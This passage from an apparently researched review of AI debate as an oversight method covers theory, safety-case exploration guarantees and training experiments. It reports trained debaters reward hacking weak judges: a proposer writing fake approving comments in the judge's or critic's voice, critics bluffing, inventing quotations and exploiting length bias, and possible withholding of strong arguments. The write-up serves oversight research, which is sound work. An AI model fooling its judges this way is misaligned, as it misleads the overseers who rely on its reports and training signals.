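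The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the estimator. The proof starts with uniform probabilities and corrects them whenever the prover could tell them apart from the true answers. Only the number of corrections matters to the proof, because it bounds the size of the resulting estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. They show that the prover answers correctly in nearly all cases at an equilibrium where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator replies almost as well as it can. They leave reaching that equilibrium to training, and recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

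*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a plainer account of the first version. In the comments on it, Irving explained that the prover and the estimator must share the same heuristics, as copies of one model do. If the prover is a different or stronger model, it may be able to steer the debate through arguments that the estimator cannot defend against. Self-play meets this requirement better than training against a separate opponent.

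Beth Barnes, who had run into obfuscated arguments in debates between people, praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting everything that might be obfuscated does not solve that. Much depends on how often a true answer has a stable argument that a model can find, which Brown-Cohen and Irving list as an open question. Barnes thought better tactics, such as using more independent evidence, might have helped the honest debaters in her experiments.

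### Learning what convinces the judge

Lechner and colleagues study debaters that begin with only a set of possible judges, without knowing how the actual judge decides. In each round, the debaters see a question, the proposer answers yes or no, both sides argue, and the debaters see the verdict. The round counts as a mistake if the proposer's answer is false, but nobody tells the debaters when that happens.

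In the usual theory, the critic's score is the number of debates it loses, and the optimal strategy is the one that loses the fewest in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues prove that every critic strategy is optimal by this standard. In the worst case, the proposer gives a true answer with an unanswerable argument in every round, so the critic loses every round whatever it does, and one that refutes every lie scores the same as one that never objects.

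They illustrate this with a small game about one question, in which the proposer opens with argument A or argument B. One of these arguments is conclusive, meaning the judge announces the true answer whatever the critic replies. After the other, the judge adopts the critic's reply as the verdict. There are four possible judges, because the true answer may be yes or no and either argument may be the conclusive one. This table shows the judge for which the true answer is yes and A is conclusive.

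| Proposer's opening | Verdict if the critic replies "yes" | Verdict if the critic replies "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |

The proposer picks an answer and an opening at random, keeps them as long as it wins, and tries another pair when it loses. A quarter of the time, it starts with the false answer "no" and opening B. A critic that replies "yes" defeats it at once. A critic that replies "no" lets it win, so the proposer repeats the false answer and wins in every later round. Against this agreeing critic, the proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. Against a critic that always contradicts it, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts.

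Lechner and colleagues therefore score the critic by its regret, which here means the number of debates it lost but could have won. The number of false answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Reinforcement learning does not train for the worst case, so a critic that sometimes replies "yes" in this game would be rewarded for it and learn. With only two replies to choose from, it would try both almost immediately. In real debates, nobody can compute the regret, because that requires knowing whether some reply, perhaps 341, would have defeated the proposer in a debate the critic lost.

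Even minimizing worst-case regret does not guarantee learning. In another example, the judge reveals the true answer to one special question whatever the debaters argue. The other questions never repeat, and the answer to each is no, but the proposer can defend it only by picking the right one of two arguments. Against a good critic, it unavoidably loses half of those rounds. A proposer that guesses afresh each time the special question comes up also loses half the time, so its worst-case regret is no higher than the regret that the other questions make unavoidable. It is therefore optimal by this standard, even though it answers wrongly half the time if every round brings the special question. Two debaters that cooperate to learn the truth would make at most one mistake in that case, because they would learn the answer from the first verdict.

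In their introduction, Lechner and colleagues describe learning as impossible for opposed debaters in such cases, but the theorem does not show this. A proposer that remembered the first verdict would also have the lowest possible worst-case regret, and it too would make at most one mistake on the special question. The example therefore shows only that this standard permits bad learners.

The result about wrong verdicts is more directly relevant to rare refutations. Suppose there are 100 possible arguments. If the true answer is yes, exactly one of them convinces the judge, and if it is no, none does. Two cooperating debaters can test two arguments per round and alternate their answers, so they finish in 50 rounds with 25 mistakes. But if the judge wrongly rejects the right argument the first ten times it appears, the debaters must try each argument eleven times before they can rule it out,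 and every method provably makes about 250 mistakes on average.

In general, if d mistakes are enough with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, k wrong answers add little more than k mistakes once k is large. The d × k lower bound assumes that the judge's errors fall where they do the most harm. If a judge missed the refutation at random in 20% of debates, a critic would need only about a quarter more attempts to get its first credit for it. The theorem describes a judge with a persistent blind spot, who can fail to credit the one argument that matters for so long that a critic with a limited budget stops trying it.

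### Evidence that no large reward is missing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and learns honesty from debate. Their argument requires that the debaters have learned to play nearly as well as possible. It also requires an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the debaters are not missing high rewards from strategies they never tried.

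Training curves can't show whether a critic has missed a refutation. Buhl and colleagues propose to show that training has settled by observing that further training brings little improvement. But a critic that never samples the refutation 341 will also stop improving, and its curve will look the same as if no refutation existed.

They worried mainly that a model might withhold strong arguments so that training cannot reinforce them. They listed separately the risk that training gets stuck in a poor local optimum, and guessed that it mattered less, but had no good evidence against it. The pass@k studies, most of which appeared around the same time or later, suggest that this second risk deserves more weight. Models in those studies had no apparent reason to hold anything back, yet they missed rewards that their starting models could earn.

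One of the sketch's ideas for obtaining a guarantee is close to a pass@k test. Developers would take many samples from a model they trust and keep the best to estimate how much a debater could gain from further exploration. In the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, such a test would have suggested that the trained model had much to gain, because the base model's pass@256 was far above the trained model's pass@1. To test a critic, developers would hold a proposer's argument fixed, sample a thousand critiques of it, and check whether the best one wins debates that the trained critic loses. The critiques should come from the starting model as well as the trained one, because training can make the starting model's solutions rarer.

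The test can detect missing reward but can't rule it out, because a thousand critiques may not include a rare refutation. Even when the test finds nothing, the critic's win rate against the lie might rise from almost nothing to 80% if training made such a refutation common. A test of this size would also have missed the answers that training reached in the experiment with an invented grammar.

A fallible judge causes the opposite error. If one spurious critique in 200 persuades the judge, a thousand critiques will include a winning one more than 99% of the time, even when the proposer's argument is sound. The test would then show that the critic had missed a reward, but one it should not learn to find. Buhl and colleagues accept that more exploration may not help when the reward is bad. Having a person check the winning critiques would help if people can judge them.

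Another idea in the sketch is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that its play was already strong. In an ordinary debate, the same test would concentrate all the critic's rollouts on a fixed set of claims, which helps it find moderately rare refutations. But the critic would still learn from its own samples, so a claim that survived might be true, or its refutation might be too rare for the critic to find even with the extra training.

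In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get a robust guarantee and called this a major gap. As a safeguard, their sketch has a version of the model trained as a checker debate each of the agent's finished research papers several times, and the company uses a paper only if it passes every time. Repetition helps if the critic occasionally finds the flaw. If the critic has a 1% chance of producing the refutation in each debate and the judge credits it 80% of the time, 100 debates would catch a false paper in 55% of cases. If the chance of producing the refutation is one in a million, they would catch about one false paper in 12,500.

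## What have debaters trained by reinforcement learning learned so far?

A 2023 attempt to train language models as debaters did not make the judge significantly more accurate. The first clear success was *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). Its debaters argued about short stories that the judge could not read, so they had more information than the judge, but not necessarily more skill.

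### Debaters that learned to quote

Each debate concerned a multiple-choice question about a story. One copy of the model defended the correct answer, and another defended the most tempting wrong one. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply. The judge was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned on human verdicts. The only parts of the story it saw were the passages the debaters quoted.

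The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on debates by people and by GPT-4, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt. A program played out debates, sampled two versions of each speech on one side, and scored them by the judge's final confidence in that side. DPO differs from standard reinforcement learning, but here it also learned only from speeches the model had produced. Each of the two rounds of data collection yielded only four examples of a second speech for each side of a question. Even if both rounds used the same questions, a refutation with a 1% chance of appearing in any one speech had only about an 8% chance of appearing at all.

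The trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the fine-tuned model it started from. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, although training did not reward the debaters for it.

The debaters learned to use more evidence, and the number of quoted words in their speeches rose by 96%. Refutation seems to have mattered little. When Arnesen and colleagues had models argue for each answer without seeing the opposing case, then gave the judge both sets of speeches, the judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for real debates. One-round debates, in which debaters cannot reply to each other, produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates.

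The transcripts contain apparent refutations. In a debate about why a family is travelling, one debater dismisses a grandfather's remark about money as a personal grievance. The other replies that a plan to have many children isn't about colonising planets. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether such replies were too weak to help or the judge failed to use good ones.

### Debate before a weaker judge

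In their August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters and the judge the same information, so the judge's disadvantage was in ability. The policy was a fine-tuned model in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and half were held out for validation. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

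Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of rewarding the proposer. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critic. In ordinary RLVR, an answer checker replaced the judge. Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for RLVR, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and RLVR.

A difference of two points is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to one problem as independent. The difference after the peak is more important. With further training, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas debate's accuracy stayed near its best. Without the correct answers, developers couldn't tell when to stop training the baseline.

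The baseline's proposer had learned to fool the judge by writing comments into its solutions in the voice of the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer counted the 128 sets of letters from 1 to 7 that could still be in the pile and assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. It also claimed that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the argument easy to follow, and the judge accepted the answer. But the secretary may have typed letter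 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are typed. Including these cases brings the total to 704. A critic could have refuted the solution by naming one missing case, but the baseline had no critic.

Judging by these results, better refutations could raise accuracy only slightly. If the critic refuted every false answer and the judge never made a mistake, the rewards would match those of an answer checker, and the proposer would presumably end up near RLVR's 77.3%. Missing refutations and mistaken verdicts together therefore lowered this run's peak accuracy by about 2.6 points, as far as a single RLVR run can show. Most of the proposer's remaining errors were on problems it did not learn to solve even with perfect rewards.

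### From conceding to objecting

For each prompt, the training program picked a turn at random, played the debate once up to that turn, and then sampled several responses. When it picked the critic's turn, it compared several critiques of the same solution, as GRPO does. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm and do not say how many critiques it sampled.

Matches between each player and opponents from slightly earlier and later in training showed that the critic improved against a fixed proposer for roughly the first quarter of training. The proposer improved against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through. After that, neither got consistently better.

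Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It had learned to convince the judge by pointing out steps the proposer had skipped or claims the proposer had not justified. It had also learned to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

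Training produced the same behaviour in the critic under two prompts, because the reward depended only on the judge. The default prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and the other instructed it to present the strongest evidence against the proposer.

One critique from late in training is a full refutation. The problem is to find the smallest possible product of two sums, x/y + y/z + z/x and y/x + z/y + x/z, where x, y and z are positive and the two sums add up to 8. The proposer treated the ratios x/y, y/z and z/x as the roots of a cubic equation. A cubic has three real roots only if its derivative has real roots, which here requires the first sum to be at least about 3.62. The proposer assumed that the sum could equal this bound and got a product of about 15.86.

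The critic replied that at this value the cubic has only one real root, so no such x, y and z exist. This is correct. At the bound the curve never turns downwards, so three real roots would all have to be equal. Their product must be 1, so each would be 1, and the sum would be 3 instead of 3.62. The solution had treated a necessary condition as sufficient, and the critic could point this out without knowing the right answer, a minimum of about 15.97. The judge checked the claim and rejected the solution.

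In another late debate, the critic attacked a correct solution to a logarithm problem. It claimed that the proposer had misused the condition for a geometric sequence, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. Both critiques contain the phrase "single, outcome-changing error", which comes from the critic's prompt, so their confident tone is little evidence that the error is real.

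Reweighting could explain this whole development. Suppose the starting critic concedes in 60% of its attempts, names a real gap in 10% and makes weak objections in the remaining 30%. If training removed the concessions and scaled up everything else in proportion, the critic would name a real gap in 25% of its attempts without having learned any new refutations.

Averaging the votes may help the quibbles persist. If a quibble wins one vote out of eight and the other critiques in its group win none, GRPO gives it the same advantage as a refutation that wins all eight votes while the others win none. The proprietary algorithm may scale its rewards differently.

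### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. For the main runs, Kenton and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for arguments that exceeded them. They think a critic trained by debate will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

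The limit applied only to the text that the judge saw. The critic could reason privately at any length, so the limit restricted what it could explain but did not shorten its search for an error. The argument from 341 fits easily into 100 words, but a critic may need more to show why a missing case in a long proof is not routine.

Even short critiques included bold type, capital letters and claims of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues accept that a critic may lie, because only its effect on the proposer's opening answer matters. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But if bluffing earns nearly as much reward as a refutation, the critic has little incentive to look for rare refutations.

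When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the critic bluffed more. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Its valid critiques mostly caught transcription mistakes, which need no search. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and the proposer more accurate, although the replies, like the critiques, were full of capital letters and accusations.

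Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at persuading the judge generalized to new problems better than mathematical skill did. The gap between training and validation rewards was much smaller with a judge than with an answer checker, and it grew less when the training set was cut to a fifth of its size. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. They measured this for the proposer. If it also holds for the critic, a persuasive bluff learned on one prompt will spread through the shared weights to almost every other prompt, while a refutation will spread only to similar prompts.

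### A critic trained on the true answers

Because the critic's reward levelled off early, Kenton and colleagues checked whether the critic could have done better. They froze the proposer, trained only the critic, and used the true answers to compute its reward. In one version, the critic itself judged whether the solution's final answer was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well on problems it had not trained on. In the other, the critic was rewarded when the original judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

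The critic that gave its own verdict could easily sample the right response, since there were only two. Even if it called a wrong answer wrong only 10% of the time, a group of eight rollouts would contain both verdicts 57% of the time, which is enough for GRPO to learn from. It could also reach the verdict by solving the problem privately and comparing answers, without learning where the error was.

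The slow progress in the other version has at least two possible causes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too noisy or too unlikely to change its judgment, which would have left good critiques unrewarded. The critic may also have produced too few good critiques. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes. The critic's task was harder than in ordinary debate because it also had to persuade the judge that correct solutions were correct.

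In the debates without training described earlier, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The true-label experiment suggests that training can improve the critic's verdicts. Getting a fixed judge to use those verdicts well seems harder.

Research outside debate has found a similar mixture. In their review of earlier work, Elasky and colleagues report that critiques written by models have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics also report problems that do not exist. Larger models are better critics, and their own work is harder to criticise. Kenton and colleagues mention SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its own mistakes over two attempts. An answer checker supplies the reward, so the model cannot earn it by fooling a judge. The model has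 to know or guess where it went wrong, but it does not have to show the mistake to anyone else.

### Spurious critiques before an easier test

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a smaller concurrent experiment in which an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was trained to debate competition problems from the MATH collection before a weaker judge. The model could already solve most of these problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens.

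The proposer became more accurate during training, and with the weakest judge it did better than a proposer trained without a critic. But the critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution first and then condemn it in the closing statement, to which the proposer could not reply. These results come from a single random seed.

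The proposer could improve while its judge got worse because the proposer learns from differences between its own rollouts. Suppose harsh critiques defeat 90% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but they still win twice as often as wrong ones, so training favours them. This works only while the proposer sometimes finds the correct solution and the difference in win rates is large enough to show up among a few rollouts. Both conditions are likely to hold on easy problems.

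The researchers behind this experiment also say that selecting among samples can only bring out behaviour that the original model has some real chance of producing. Reinforcement learning, they say, can explore behaviour that started with a probability near zero, after many small updates to the weights. This offers some hope for learning rare refutations, but they did not test it. Their critic learned a tone of voice, which a model can adopt without any searching.

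### Choosing the strongest of many critiques

If training only reweights the critiques a model already gives, picking the best of several should show roughly what training would achieve. Arcadia Alignment tried this with the nested selection procedure described earlier, without training any model. Most of its results come from 28 questions on coding, grid puzzles and formal proofs, each of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in 5% to 60% of attempts. The main judge was an open Qwen model that had to give a one-word answer, yes or no, and the score was its probability of answering "yes".

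On the coding questions, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy, so the judge was easy to fool. Adding one unselected critique of each solution removed the problem. Using the best of ten critiques instead made almost no further difference to the proposer's accuracy in any of the three domains. Arcadia Alignment got broadly the same result with other debaters, other judges and 30 randomly chosen questions.

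This is the most direct evidence so far on how much reweighting a critic helps, and it suggests that the gain is small, though the estimates were too uncertain to detect a small gain. Stronger selection relies on fewer of the 50 critiques, so the estimates become noisier where the effect should be largest. On two of the three domains, accuracy was already close to its ceiling once the proposer could reply to the critique, which left the critic little room to improve it.

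Results for individual questions varied widely around this average. Selecting the critic helped on five of ten coding questions, because the strongest critiques gave an input on which the program failed and the weaker ones did not. Selection made results worse on another question, where even the strongest critique gave no such input.

In one of the questions where it helped, a walker moves at random on a star-shaped network with N arms of M points each, and the program must calculate the average number of steps the walker needs to visit every point. The proposer had guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) from a single sample. With N = 2 and M = 1, the network is a centre with one point on either side. The formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5, because the first step from the centre reaches one of the points and getting from there to the other takes four steps on average.

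Two critiques tested this input, where the correct value is 5. The weaker one calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work there, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. The stronger one calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on this input, but the critic's calculation was wrong, and the same mistake could have appeared to refute a correct formula. The judge answered in one word, so it had no room to redo the calculation.

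The question on which selection hurt involved a similar slip. The program looked for the cheapest combination of two kinds of machine, using a search method that works only if the cost falls to a minimum and then rises. The strongest critique argued that the cost can rise and fall repeatedly, and tested two inputs. For one of them, the three possible costs are 9, 10 and 8, so the cost does rise and then fall. But the critic wrote 7 instead of 10 and missed the evidence. (The program would still have given the right answer there, because it tries every option when there are only three.)

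In both cases, the critic looked for the right kind of evidence but got the arithmetic wrong. Arcadia Alignment had switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, which probably made this worse. Selection can only choose among the calculations in the pool. But training on easier prompts could make each calculation more reliable, which would raise the chance of a correct counterexample on prompts where the critic had never produced one. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the kind of improvement that matters most for rare refutations.

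A follow-up analysis posted in reply to the study found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques raised the proposer's accuracy a great deal, while selecting the most damaging critique added very little, except on coding questions with both a critique and a reply. Rare refutations can't explain much of the gain from averaging, because one that appears in 2% of critiques can change the average score by at most 2 percentage points. Most of the gain presumably comes from cancelling the noise in the judge's reactions to common critiques.

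Kenton and colleagues, however, found that untrained critics gave no advantage over the baseline in preliminary runs, and they concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment prompts its critic never to concede, so the critic attacks from the start without training, whereas the default critic in the DeepMind study had to learn to stop agreeing. A proposer can also adapt to a frozen critic's weaknesses over a long training run, but it has little opportunity to do so with ten samples.

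### A prover that barely changed

In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator takes the critic's place and can win by lowering a probability, without finding a refutation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play it on questions about long stories. Most of the work used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and at most 100 iterations. They trained the estimator directly to match a stronger model's verdicts, updating it at every iteration. They updated the prover with GRPO only at every fifth iteration, so it got about 20 updates.

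The prover hardly changed during training. Its KL divergence from the starting model stayed flat, and its average reward remained mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear trend. Short runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models did no better, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. In a printed debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims have little to do with the claim they should support, and the estimator's probabilities stay near one half.

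Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training cannot learn from the protocol's incentives, and that scale is not the only reason. The experiment is too small to support this. A model that cannot break a claim into relevant parts is not yet debating as the protocol requires, and 20 updates with three debates per question would teach it little anyway. Guan and Hou themselves list the small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts as limitations.

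### Did the critics learn refutations that their starting models lacked?

None of these debate experiments compares a trained critic's refutations with many samples from its starting model, the way the pass@k studies did for solvers.

| Experiment | What changed the debaters | Comparison with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | DPO on pairs of speeches | Wins in head-to-head debates, amount of quotation |
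| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on both roles | Matches between nearby points in training, transcripts from early and late |
| Concurrent experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning on both roles | Proposer's accuracy and judge's errors over time |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection from a pool, no training | The pool is the starting model's own output |
| Guan and Hou | GRPO for the prover only | KL divergence, which stayed flat |

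The head-to-head wins in the study by Arnesen and colleagues show that the trained model's typical speech was better than the starting model's. The starting model might still have written an equally good speech in a hundred attempts. In the DeepMind run, matches between models from nearby points in training show when the critic stopped improving against the current proposer, but not which of its arguments were new.

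The refutation of the cubic solution appears in a single transcript, from 65% of the way through training. The starting model might have made the same objection in one critique out of five, and training might only have removed the concessions around it. Or the starting model might have missed it in thousands of attempts, and the critic might have learned to test boundary cases from debates about other problems. Kenton and colleagues' results fit both explanations.
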